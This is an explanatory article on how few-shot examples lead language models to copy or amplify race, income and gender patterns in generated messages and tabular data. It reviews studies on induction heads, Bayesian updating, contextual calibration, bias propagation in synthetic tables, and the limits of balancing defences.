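# How few-shot examples lead language models to repeat or exaggerate race, income and other sensitive attributes, and what zero-shot prompts do instead

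## What are few-shot, zero-shot, persona-only and situational prompts?

A large language model is a program that generates text by continuing the text it is given, called a prompt. Researchers and companies use prompts to make models write fictional customer profiles, answer surveys in place of people, fill tables with invented records and sort real applications. Many of these prompts mention race, income, gender or another sensitive attribute, which is a personal characteristic that can be a basis for unfair treatment. Some also include sample messages, records or answers as examples for the model to follow. If the examples mention a sensitive attribute, the model may repeat it where it isn't needed or give it more weight than it has among real people. Leaving out the examples may not solve the problem, because models can exaggerate group traits without them.

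### One task, three prompts

Suppose a city housing office wants to test a new system for sorting its mail, and needs 100 invented messages from tenants who want help with rent. The shortest way to ask a model for them is a persona-only prompt, which says who the model should speak as and nothing about what has happened:

> You are a Black woman with a low income. You rent your home. Write a message to the housing office.

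The model has to make up a reason for writing, and the prompt offers only race, sex, income and tenancy to build one from. A situational prompt supplies the reason:

> A tenant lost ten hours of work a week in March. Rent of $1,200 is due on Friday and the tenant has $850. Write the tenant's message asking the housing office for help.

A few-shot prompt shows the model what such messages look like:

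> Write a message from a tenant who asks the housing office for help with rent. Follow these examples.
>
> 1. "I am a Black mother of two on a low income and I can't pay this month's rent. Please help."
> 2. "As a Latino man with a low income, I am behind on rent and need to know what support there is."
> 3. "My car broke down and the repair took most of my rent money. Can I pay in two parts?"

Two of the three examples mention race and low income. The person who chose them may have wanted only their length and tone, but the prompt doesn't specify which features to keep. If 67 of the 100 new messages name the tenant's race, the model has matched the proportion in the examples, but the office probably has the wrong test set.

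The terms "few-shot" and "zero-shot" come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A few-shot prompt contains a few demonstrations of the task, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only a written instruction. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed in all three cases. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) notes that newer "many-shot" prompts have made the meaning of "few" less precise. For most purposes, the important distinction is between no examples and at least one.

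"Few-shot" and "zero-shot" describe only whether a prompt contains examples. The persona-only and situational prompts above are both zero-shot. If the office added the persona, the situation or both to its three examples, the prompt would still be few-shot. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, lists role and persona prompting under zero-shot methods, which can give the impression that a persona is an alternative to examples.

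In *Are Prompts All You Need?*, Binkhonain and Alfayaz (2025) tested personas and examples both separately and together. They asked models to classify software requirements as functional or non-functional, with and without the persona of an experienced analyst, and with zero, one, three or five examples. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.73 out of 1 with neither, 0.82 with the persona, 0.86 with five examples and 0.88 with both. The small model Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.67 with neither, 0.79 with the persona, 0.61 with five examples and 0.37 with both. The test set held only about 60 requirements, so small differences mean little, and the task had nothing to do with people. But the drop to 0.37 is hard to attribute to noise and suggests that a persona's effect can depend on whether examples accompany it.

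A persona and an example can contain the same facts. *Using AI for User Representation* (Salminen, Amin and Jansen, 2025), a review of persona prompts, quotes two prompts about Shea, a 33-year-old woman with Down syndrome. One tells the model that it is Shea. The other presents her profile as a sample to show the model which fields a profile should have. Her age and disability are instructions in the first prompt but incidental in the second, where a model that carries them over into the next profile has made a mistake.

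Published prompts often mix the formats. The persona generator in *An Empathy-Based Sandbox Approach to Bridge the Privacy Gap* (2023) has blanks for race, gender and annual income. Its instructions are to create a person who represents the US population and to make the result look like the examples that follow, which conflict if the examples aren't representative. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) separates its personas from its survey questions and scenarios. Its simplest persona lists sex, age, education and income. For a longer version, a model expands the demographic data into a 120–150 word biography, with race suggested as one of the details to include. The model may therefore choose a person's race partly based on their income, even without examples.

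### How common demographic personas are

Salminen and colleagues collected 83 persona prompts from 27 research articles. Demographic attributes appear in the prompts from 21 of those articles, or 78%, which is well below the "nearly all" in the paper's abstract. Demographics make up 78 of the 150 attributes that the prompts request. Age appears 16 times, gender 11, income 5, ethnicity 2 and race 1.

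*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that use personas, all from leading AI and language-processing venues. Gender appears in 25 of them, age in 19, race or ethnicity in 17 and economic status in 5. Thirty of the studies name no demographic attribute in their main text, so race or ethnicity appears in about half of the 33 that do. A prompt may state the attribute directly, as in "Your race is Black." Other studies use first-person statements, stated preferences, real chat logs or rows of survey data. Only 22 of the 63 discuss whether their personas represent the people they stand for.

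The two reviews cover different fields, which may explain the gap. Most of the articles Salminen and colleagues reviewed generate profiles of the users of a product or service, though several use personas to study the models themselves, including their biases. Batzner and colleagues reviewed AI and language-processing research and found that "You are" prompts were especially common in studies of fairness and bias.

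Outside research, assigned roles also seem to be far more common than examples. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, analysed 57,640 prompts from public GitHub code. Role assignment made up over 45% of the technique uses they recorded, and sample outputs made up 3.34%. These figures aren't percentages of prompts, and an assigned role may be a job title with no demographic content.

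### Copying, irrelevant mention and exaggeration

Complaints about race or income in a model's output often run together three different failures.

Copying means reproducing an attribute, or its frequency, from the examples. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports a clear early case. The model had to rewrite sentences so that they no longer concerned a sensitive attribute, in this case transgender identity. The prompt contained seven examples, the last two about beauty pageants and the New Zealand weightlifter Laurel Hubbard. The model's responses to 100 other sentences included 31 references to weightlifters, 22 to New Zealand and 5 to beauty queens or pageants.

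A mention of an attribute is irrelevant if the task doesn't call for it, wherever the mention came from. In the housing messages, it makes sense to state a tenant's income because it may determine whether the office can help, but race has no bearing on a request to pay in two parts. If a model copies both attributes from the examples, the mention of race is therefore irrelevant, while the mention of income may be useful.

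A model exaggerates an attribute when it gives it more frequency, prominence or influence than the examples or the real population warrant. If two of three examples mention race but 95 of 100 outputs do, the model has exaggerated its frequency. Exaggerated influence is harder to detect because an attribute can affect outputs that never mention it. For example, every message written for a Black tenant might describe an eviction notice, while few of the others do. If no message names the tenant's race, a word search for race would miss this pattern.

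To call an influence exaggerated, we need to know how large it is among people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) sets a standard for synthetic respondents, which are models prompted to answer a survey as a particular person would. Their answers should be about as predictable from the persona as the answers of matching humans are. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) made a similar comparison using data from 263 Lithuanian employees. They gave 37 models real employees' profiles, changed one field at a time and measured how far the answers moved. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, compared with a difference of 0.46 between human managers and non-managers. These averages are close, but the models' shift exceeded the human difference in 52% of the individual comparisons, and in one model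 it reached 1.38 where the human difference was 0.64. The study did not test changes to race or income.

### Three basic measures

The mention rate is the proportion of outputs that state an attribute. If 60 of the 100 tenant messages state the writer's race, the mention rate for race is 0.60.

The group share is the proportion of outputs that belong to a given group, and it depends on the denominator. Suppose 45 of those 60 messages come from tenants who say they are Black. The Black share is 75% of the messages that state a race and 45% of all messages. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an attribute can be read from the output, then computes shares among those outputs only. Without the first figure, readers couldn't tell whether a 75% share was based on 60 messages or four.

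Statistical parity difference compares how often two groups get a favourable outcome. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for measuring bias, defines it as the rate in the unprivileged group minus the rate in the privileged group. If a model generates records for 100 women and 100 men, and gives a high income to 40 of the women and 55 of the men, the difference is 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15. The same formula works for decisions, such as which tenants get help, and for the records in a dataset. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) uses it to track how skewed examples affect generated tables. Zero means only that the rates are equal, so a model that gave nobody a high income would also score zero.

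### What "balanced" can mean

A balanced output is one that meets a stated target, but people often call an output balanced without stating the target. Suppose a new set of 100 messages for an office has 50 from Black tenants and 50 from white tenants, while the office's real tenants are 30% Black and 70% white. Race comes up in 45 of the messages, though it isn't relevant to any of the requests. The sorting system marks 20 of the Black tenants' messages and 30 of the white tenants' messages as urgent, even though the two groups describe similar need.

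| Meaning of "balanced" | What it requires | What the set has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 Black, 50 white | 50 and 50 | Pass |
| Population shares | 30 Black, 70 white | 50 and 50 | Fail |
| Equal treatment | Equal rates of "urgent" | 40% and 60%, a difference of −0.20 | Fail |
| Mention only where relevant | No mention of race | 45 mentions | Fail |

Changing the mix to 30 and 70 would reverse the first two results and leave the others unchanged. Deleting every mention of race would fix the last row, but the sorting system might still treat the groups differently if names or neighbourhoods indicated race.

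Even when every group is meant to get an equal share, whoever chooses the categories determines how large that share is. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), which deals with generated images, uses a uniform target that gives each of *m* groups a share of 1/*m*. Each racial group therefore gets 25% if there are four categories and 20% if there are five.

Zheng and colleagues asked six models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split would be 50%. The models overshot all three figures, but the choice of figure determines by how much and whether that counts as a failure. How to justify a target is also disputed, and one could hold that fiction needs no demographic target.

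### Consistent and wrong

Consistency is how little the results change across repeated runs, rewordings or ways of signalling the same group. A model can be consistent across one of these but not another. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave models the same questionnaire twice, average answers to an item changed by 0.05 points on the rating scale. When they switched the questionnaire between Lithuanian and English, the averages changed by 0.26 points.

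Prompts also differ in how they signal a group. A prompt can state that a tenant is Hispanic or just sign the message with a Hispanic surname, and *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) includes both methods in its comparison of persona prompts. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared names, explicit statements and conversation histories as cues for the same group, and found that the results differed by cue. If a study uses only one kind of cue, its findings about "Hispanic tenants" may therefore reflect the cue rather than the group.

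High consistency is not evidence of accuracy. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran 30 profiles through each of 31 models 20 times and scored the models' reliability, where 1 means identical answers on every repeat. The median model scored 0.87, and 23 of the 31 scored at least 0.78, the published figure for humans. The researchers then used synthetic answers from all 37 models in the study to fit equations that predict work performance from attitudes and engagement, and tested the equations on real employees. An equation fitted to other humans had an R² of 0.28, meaning it explained 28% of the variation in performance. The equations fitted to synthetic answers had an average R² of −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Similarly, a model that put race into exactly 67 of every 100 rent messages on every run would be perfectly consistent, but the housing office still couldn't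 use the messages.

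## Why do models copy what is in their examples?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model treats the housing office's three sample messages as the start of a document and the new message as its continuation.

In ordinary documents, a word that has come up once tends to come up again. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that, in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a token had appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to recur. They also trained small models on prompts from which they had removed the words that came up again later. These models predicted text less well than models trained on prompts with the same number of random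 words removed. Reusing earlier words therefore helps a model predict text, which is what it is trained to do.

### How a model finds text to repeat

Researchers have identified part of the mechanism behind this copying. An attention head is a component that lets the calculation for one token draw on earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a kind called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. When a text that contains "The cat sat on the mat" reaches "The cat" again, an induction head favours "sat" as the next word.

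Suppose a new rent message begins "I am a", and the first example contains the same words followed by "Black mother of two on a low income". An induction head would raise the probability of "Black", and then of "mother" if the model wrote "Black". The head doesn't need to represent race to do this, and it would do the same if the example said "I am a keen gardener".

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models depend on induction heads by switching them off in a task that required learning artificial token sequences from the prompt. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

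Matching sequences can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?*, Pu, Wan and colleagues (2024) scrambled both the words and the turns in their example dialogues. Baidu's model Ernie still gave better replies with more scrambled examples, even though their word order no longer carried useful information.

### How repetition strengthens a pattern

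When Yan and colleagues repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt, the probability that LLaMA-7B would put "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating strings of random words had the same effect. When the researchers kept only two tokens fixed and replaced everything around them, the earlier token still made the later one more likely. After several repetitions, the probability of the later token rose from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent and to 0.2 if other tokens separated them. The effect was stronger in larger models.

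This matters for the rent messages because both examples that state a race also state a low income. These examples could make the model more likely to mention race and income, and also more likely to link race with low income.

Yan and colleagues also tested something close to an incidental detail. They gave LLaMA-65B multiple-choice questions, with examples in which a polite phrase such as "Looking forward to your choice" appeared whenever the answer was D. They then added the phrase to all 1,140 test questions, whatever the answer was. With one such example, accuracy on questions whose answer was D rose from 49.5% to 63.6%. An ordinary example, without the phrase, raised it from 52.3% to 59.7%, so about half of the 14-point gain seems to come from the phrase. Accuracy on the other questions fell by about two points. More examples didn't increase the effect, so the pull towards D is modest,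 far weaker than the near-certainty seen with "Answer is A".

### Examples as evidence

Another explanation is that models use the examples as evidence about what the text is supposed to be. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that learning from examples works roughly like Bayesian updating, in which a reasoner starts with a prior (a set of probabilities held before seeing the evidence) and revises it as evidence comes in. For a language model, the prior comes from training and the evidence from the prompt.

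The arithmetic is simple for a detail that is either present or absent. Suppose a model's prior is worth *a* earlier messages that state the writer's race and *b* that don't. If *k* of the *n* examples state it, the expected mention rate is

(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, the model's rate starts at 10%. The office's examples, two out of three, raise it to 3/13, or 23%. Six out of nine would raise it to 37%, and 20 out of 30 to 53%. The rate approaches two-thirds, the proportion in the examples, as the evidence outweighs the prior.

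*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on biased coins, where the correct estimate is easy to calculate. Every model favoured heads before it had seen any flips. Stating the bias in words ("When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time") had little effect on models without instruction training, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60–80%. Showing example flips worked better, and three were enough to improve the estimates considerably, though even 100 did not remove the error completely. The estimates broadly followed Bayes' rule, except that older flips counted for less. If this carries over to writing, an instruction to mention race in 10% of messages could have less effect than three examples that mention it more often.

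A model that updated correctly on its examples would copy them, but its mention rate would not rise above the examples' two-thirds unless its prior was already higher. *BayesBench* (2026) suggests one way that models could exaggerate. It showed models a series of 100 coin flips and asked for a prediction after each. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved their estimates towards 0% or 100% when the correct figure was far from both. A model that overshot like this could see a mention in two examples out of three and produce one in 95 messages out of 100. The method of picking tokens could also cause exaggeration, because a program that always takes the most likely option turns a 60% chance of stating race into a certainty.

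### Why race comes along with the format

The office wanted the model to copy only the length and tone of its examples, but nothing in the prompt separates those features from race and income. At least two descriptions of the task fit the examples. Tenants might write short requests that state their race 5% of the time, or they might write the same requests but state it two-thirds of the time. The probability of getting the office's three examples is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.002, under the 5% description. Under the two-thirds description it is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.15, which is 62 times higher. A Bayesian reader would still favor the 5% description only if they had initially considered it more than 62 times as likely as the other. This calculation treats the examples as a random sample of rent messages, which they aren't, but the prompt doesn't show that.

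Models favor some features over others when several fit the examples equally well. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models relied much more on a text's sentiment than on its punctuation. Instructions could shift such preferences, but strong preferences were hard to overcome. If the same holds for generated text, a meaningful detail such as race is more likely to carry over from the examples than a detail of punctuation.

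### Frequent answers, recent answers and a correction

The mix and order of the examples also affect what a model repeats. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 tends to give the answer that is most common in the examples (majority-label bias) or the answers that come last (recency bias).

In one test, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 completed factual statements after seeing four examples. It repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, though one of those answers was correct only 24.7% of the time. It gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than that answer was correct, and the fourth's 16.1 points more often. In a film-review task, three positive examples followed by a negative one led the model to call nearly 90% of reviews negative, so the last example can outweigh the majority. The office's last example is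 the one about the car, which doesn't mention race. Moving it to the top might make the model mention race more often.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. It works as follows:

1. Keep the examples and replace the real input with something empty, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each answer. With one pair of film-review examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, when an unbiased model would give 50%.
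3. Divide the probabilities for each real input by the ones for the empty input, and choose the answer with the highest result.

A review that scores 58% positive and 42% negative would normally count as positive. Calibration divides these scores by 0.618 and 0.382, which gives 0.94 for positive and 1.10 for negative, so the review counts as negative.

Contextual calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With four examples, the largest GPT-3 improved from 61.0% to 85.9% at sorting news by topic, but its accuracy at completing facts barely changed (62.0% before, 61.8% after). *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that the method can be unreliable on inputs of several sentences when its estimate of the bias is inaccurate. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) refines the approach by treating each example as a Bayesian update to the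 expected answer.

Contextual calibration could help the housing office sort messages into "urgent" and "not urgent", but it is less suited to writing them. Race can come up anywhere in a message and in many wordings, but Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token of a generated answer. The method also assumes that an empty input should give every option an equal score. If the options were "states race" and "does not state race", that would mean aiming to mention race in half of the messages, which the office doesn't want.

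### Copying numbers and copying replies

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play a game designed for people. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra shekels, so 19 beats 20, 18 beats 19, and so on. In the original experiment, people typically chose 17.

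The researchers first ran each model 1,000 times without examples, and most models chose mainly 19 or 20. The few-shot prompt included three sample answers with the reasoning behind them, either 18, 19 and 20 or 11, 12 and 13. The models' choices typically clustered around the set they saw. The low set is the more convincing test, because most models already chose high numbers without examples. By contrast, giving the models personas based on 143 real people, including their race and income, did not make the answers more varied or more human.

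Gao and colleagues compare this to a demand effect, in which people in an experiment work out what the researcher wants and provide it. The Bayesian account is simpler, because it takes three low answers as evidence that answers in this document are low. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, or between copying a number and following the sample reasoning that led to it.

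Pu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Ernie to converse as six Chinese-language characters, each with a detailed background, and varied the example dialogues in the prompt. In one condition, every example had the same persona and conversation as the test and differed only in the final reply. Human writers had supplied five replies for each conversation, so prompts with more than five examples repeated some. As the repeats increased, the models' replies became more like the human ones until they were exact copies, which the researchers confirmed by reading the replies.

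Even before any replies were repeated, these near-identical examples worked badly. With five of them, GPT-4's replies scored 0.19 out of 1 for quality, compared with 0.24 for randomly chosen dialogues and 0.48 for written instructions alone. The scores came from an automated judge that agreed only loosely with experts, so small gaps mean little. The copying occurred only when replies were repeated and the example conversation was identical to the one in the test. Random dialogues did not have this effect. An office that fills its prompt with near-duplicates of one tenant's message is at more risk of copied replies than one that uses 10 different messages.

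### From words and numbers to race and income

Researchers have measured copying in experiments on letters, coins and film reviews. They have also measured how far race and income shares carry over from examples into generated data, and the weightlifting case showed that details associated with a sensitive attribute can pass from examples into unrelated text. They have measured the connection between these two sets of findings less thoroughly.

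The claim that induction heads or repetition cause that transfer is an inference. To test it, researchers could switch off a model's induction heads while it writes rent messages, then count how many messages still mention race. The effect of example order on race mentions is easier to check, because it only requires moving the car message. The idea that overconfidence in coin-flip estimates explains exaggerated race shares is the most speculative, because it assumes that a model handles a demographic detail in free text the way it handles heads and tails.

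### Do newer models copy less?

GPT-3 and LLaMA are now several generations old, and some newer models copy much less in at least one setting. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models a small invented language in each prompt. The ending "-or" might mean big, "-um" might mean one, and "-nak" might mean many. The model sees that one big zud is "zud-or-um" and has to write the word for many big wugs. Applying the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

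The researchers measured the copy's share of these two answers' combined probability. It was 73–91% for the five Pythia models, which date from 2023, and close to 0% for Qwen3-8B. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the share was 80% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and 9% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Training seems to matter more. When the researchers continued training one small model, with 3% of the new text coming from documents that define such endings and then use them, the copy's share fell from 82% to near zero.

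*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) reported less encouraging results on how small models copy numbers from their written working into their final answers. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened the copying. Two models with 7–8 billion parameters copied more selectively, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, found heavy copying in seven reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The models worked on arithmetic problems hidden in long documents. When the documents grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of three-token sequences in the working that also appeared in the prompt rose from 20% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 42% to 71% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Some overlap is necessary because a model has to restate the figures it uses, but DeepSeek-V3.2 copied more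 irrelevant text when it answered wrongly. The study tested long documents rather than sets of examples, and text copied into the working may never reach the answer.

The invented-language test also differs from the rent prompt in that its prompts state the rule. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculated how many examples a written description can replace. They used a numerical prediction task with five unknown quantities. In their mathematical model, a very precise description of all five is worth about 106 examples, but it is worth fewer than five if there is a one-in-ten chance that it belongs to a different task. Language models that answered without reasoning made far less use of precise descriptions than they should have, while most came close to the ideal with reasoning switched on.

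A description that covers only three of the five quantities helps about as much as three examples, however precise it is, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the two it leaves out. Similarly, the office's one-sentence instruction leaves open whether the tenant should state a race, so even a model that followed it perfectly would have to decide that from its training and the three examples.

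## How much of the race and income mix in the examples reaches generated data?

Copying is easier to measure in tables than in rent messages, because every row can have fields for race and income. If the housing office asked a model for 5,000 invented tenant records, the office could compare the share of Black tenants in the examples with the share in the output.

In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues ran this kind of test on four open models: Mistral-7B, Granite-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B. Their prompts contained 20 to 100 example records and usually asked for two more. For each setting, they repeated the request until they had 5,000 rows, changing and reshuffling the examples every ten requests. The results on race and income come mainly from two public datasets. Adult contains US census records and is normally used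 to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains criminal-justice records and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years.

Adding examples can change a model's output even if the examples aren't skewed, for instance because the prompt gets longer. To account for this, the researchers first had each model generate records without examples, then used some of those records as examples in a new prompt and took the output as the baseline. They then changed the race to Black in a growing fraction of these examples and left the other fields alone.

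### Group shares follow the examples

With 80 examples, the share of Black people in the output rose almost linearly with their share in the examples. This happened in all four models, and the share of women followed the same pattern. With 20 examples, the output stayed closer to the baseline, and adding more examples moved it towards their mix.

The researchers also measured how far the generated table drifted from the baseline across all fields. They fitted a line between the drift in the examples and the drift in the output, and its slope rose in every model as they added examples. The drift was more regular in some models than in others. Qwen-70B reproduced changes in gender almost perfectly, but when the racial mix of the examples changed, its overall drift departed from a straight line, even though its share of Black people still followed one.

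Recasens and colleagues describe the output as a weighted mix of two distributions:

output ≈ (1 − *α*) × (zero-shot distribution) + *α* × Φ(distribution in the examples)

The zero-shot distribution is what the model generates without examples. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the number of examples. Φ is any change the model makes to the examples' mix when reproducing it.

Suppose 12% of the tenants a model generates without examples are Black, 60% of the tenants in the examples are Black, and the examples have a weight of 0.7. If Φ changes nothing, the expected share is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 60%, or about 46%. If more examples raised the weight to 0.9, the share would be about 55%. The Bayesian formula for mention rates in the previous section has the same form. There, the model's prior counted as ten messages, so 20 examples had a weight of 0.67 and 80 examples had a weight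 of 0.89.

If Φ leaves the examples' share unchanged, the share of generated tenants who are Black must stay between 12% and 60% at any weight. For that share to reach 65% at a weight of 0.7, Φ would have to raise the examples' 60% to about 88%. That would be amplification, whereas a share that rises towards 60% without exceeding it is proportional copying.

The race shares in the study look like proportional copying, since they move closer to the examples' share as the number of examples grows. The paper sometimes calls this amplification, meaning that the skew in the output grows with more examples, whether or not it exceeds the skew in the examples. The formula is also hard to test as it stands, because some combination of *α* and Φ could fit almost any output, and the researchers fitted straight lines to their results without estimating the two separately.

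### Models also copy links with income

Examples with equal numbers of Black and white tenants can still link race to income. If half of the office's example tenants are Black and half are white, but nearly all the Black tenants have low incomes, a model could reproduce both the equal split and the income gap.

Recasens and colleagues tested this with gender and income. They gave half of the men in their examples high incomes and varied the proportion of women who had them. They told the models to generate the same number of records for each group. The proportion of generated women with high incomes rose with the proportion in the examples, while the proportion for men stayed near one half. The gap between men and women widened faster with 80 examples than with 20.

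All four models changed women's incomes much more than men's. Qwen-70B had the steepest slopes, and Mixtral-8x7B had a steeper slope than the smaller Mistral-7B. In Mistral-7B's output, some of the change also reached men's incomes. The larger models therefore seem to copy a link between a group and an outcome more precisely, but four models are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in training.

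The models could also pick up a link that involved race and gender together. One experiment used examples in which high incomes were more common among Black women and white men than among white women and Black men. A comparison of all women with all men, or of all Black people with all white people, could miss this pattern because the changes partly cancel out. With unskewed examples, Granite-8B gave high incomes to roughly 30–50% of each of the four groups. With skewed examples, the rate rose for Black women and white men and fell or levelled off for the others. The gap again widened with more examples. Someone who controls part of a shared set of examples could use this effect to skew a dataset.

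### When the output overshoots the examples

In a second set of experiments, the researchers replaced 30% or 60% of the real records used as examples with invented ones that linked a group to an outcome. For COMPAS, the invented records showed Black defendants who had reoffended. The gap in the generated data is the absolute difference between the reoffending rates of Black defendants and everyone else (the absolute statistical parity difference).

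With 60% of the examples replaced, the gap in one set of examples was 36 percentage points. The gap in the generated data was 33 points for Granite-8B, 41 for Mixtral-8x7B, 43 for Mistral-7B and 85 for Qwen-70B. The 36-point figure comes from a separate test of a filtering method, which may have used different examples. A different draw of examples could explain the small differences for the first three models, but it is much less likely to explain the result for Qwen-70B, whose gap was more than twice the gap in the examples.

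The result was different on the Adult dataset. The target group was married women from the United States. The examples had an income gap of 84 points, but no model's output had a gap above 59 points. The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. When the researchers replaced 30% of the examples, Qwen-70B's gap on Adult grew by 24 points according to the main results, but the appendix gives a confidence interval of 58 to 84 points. Both figures show the gap growing.

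Qwen-70B's generated COMPAS records also had a large gap before the researchers replaced any examples, at 51 points compared with about 13 in the real data. Recasens and colleagues attribute gaps in this condition to bias the model already had. If so, the formula could explain the 51 points without amplification, provided that Qwen-70B's gap was even larger with no examples. Either way, the output exaggerates the gap in the real records.

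These gaps can affect decisions when someone trains another program on the generated data. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, on COMPAS records generated by Mistral-7B and tested it on real people's records. Replacing 60% of the examples increased the gap in its predictions from 5 to 35 points. Its F1 score, a measure of how well it predicts, barely changed (0.52 before, 0.55 after), so someone who checked only that score would miss the larger gap.

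### What the defences leave uncorrected

Recasens and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the gap. In the main comparison, each prompt started with 80 examples, 30% of them invented. Four of the methods removed some examples before generation:

- The random subset served as a comparison, since using fewer examples could itself weaken the effect.
- Group balancing kept equal numbers from each group.
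- Outcome balancing, which the paper calls Fair-SPD, removed one example at a time until the groups' outcome rates differed by no more than 2 points.
- Correlation filtering removed the examples whose features were most strongly associated with race.

The fifth method kept all the examples and told the model to assign the outcome equally often to every race. The table shows the race gap in the generated COMPAS records, in percentage points.

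| Method | Granite-8B | Mixtral-8x7B | Qwen-70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 25 | 25 | 72 |
| Random subset | 26 | 33 | 65 |
| Group balancing | 21 | 25 | 56 |
| Outcome balancing | 19 | 22 | 61 |
| Correlation filtering | 22 | 29 | 64 |
| Instruction for equal outcomes | 19 | 18 | 6 |

The outcome-balancing result for Qwen-70B is the most informative. The examples had a gap of at most 2 points, but the model's output had a gap of 61. The model could not have copied a gap that large from the examples' outcome rates, so the gap must have come largely from its training or from how it interpreted other details in the records.

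The instruction for equal outcomes reduced the same gap to 6 points, but a classifier trained on the data had an F1 score of 0.39, compared with 0.56 in the main experiment without a defence. On Adult, the instruction left Mixtral-8x7B's gap unchanged at 27 points.

Outcome balancing worked much better for Qwen-70B on Adult, where it reduced the gap in the generated data from 35 points to 5. The classifier trained on that data predicted high incomes at nearly equal rates for the two groups, but the difference between the groups in how often it correctly identified high earners grew from 9 points to 36.

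Requiring one record per group, as in the gender and income experiments, fixes only the group shares. The links with income still came through.

The original prompts also included an instruction to "mirror the causal structure and feature-label distributions" of the examples, so the researchers had asked for some of the copying. When they removed this instruction in a test of Mistral-7B and Granite-8B on COMPAS, the gap still grew as they added invented records. They did not test an instruction that forbids mirroring.

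Filtering out unusual records with a standard outlier detector removed every invented COMPAS example, but also 47% of the real ones. On Adult, it removed 94% of the invented examples and 44% of the real ones, and the gap in the remaining set rose from 84 points to 94. The detector also needed real data for training, which an office that relies on generated records may not have.

### Balanced examples do not guarantee balanced data

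In a University of Cambridge master's thesis, *Mitigating and Assessing Bias and Fairness in Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Tabular Data*, Subah (2024) tested some of the same ideas on COMPAS. The thesis describes the model as GPT-4o, but the experiments used the smaller GPT-4o mini. Subah ran each condition five times, generating 1,000 records per run.

The main comparison used 40 examples chosen in three ways. Random examples were chosen without regard to race, with equal numbers of people who did and didn't reoffend. Balanced examples also had equal reoffending rates for Black and white defendants. Reversed examples had reoffending rates of 30% for Black defendants and 70% for white defendants, a 40-point gap in the opposite direction from the real data. Subah gave the model each set with and without instructions describing the task. The table gives the average size of the race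 gap in the output, in percentage points.

| Examples | With instructions | Examples only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| Balanced | 13.0 | 16.6 |
| Reversed | 32.1, in the opposite direction | 52.3, in the opposite direction |

The real data had a gap of 13.5 points, so balanced examples with instructions produced output about as unequal as the real data. Subah nevertheless concludes that balanced sampling reduces bias. The evidence comes mostly from classifiers trained on the data generated without instructions. For one of these, a decision tree, balancing the examples reduced the gap in predictions from 27 points to 16, but it also reduced accuracy from 59% to 53%, which is not much better than guessing.

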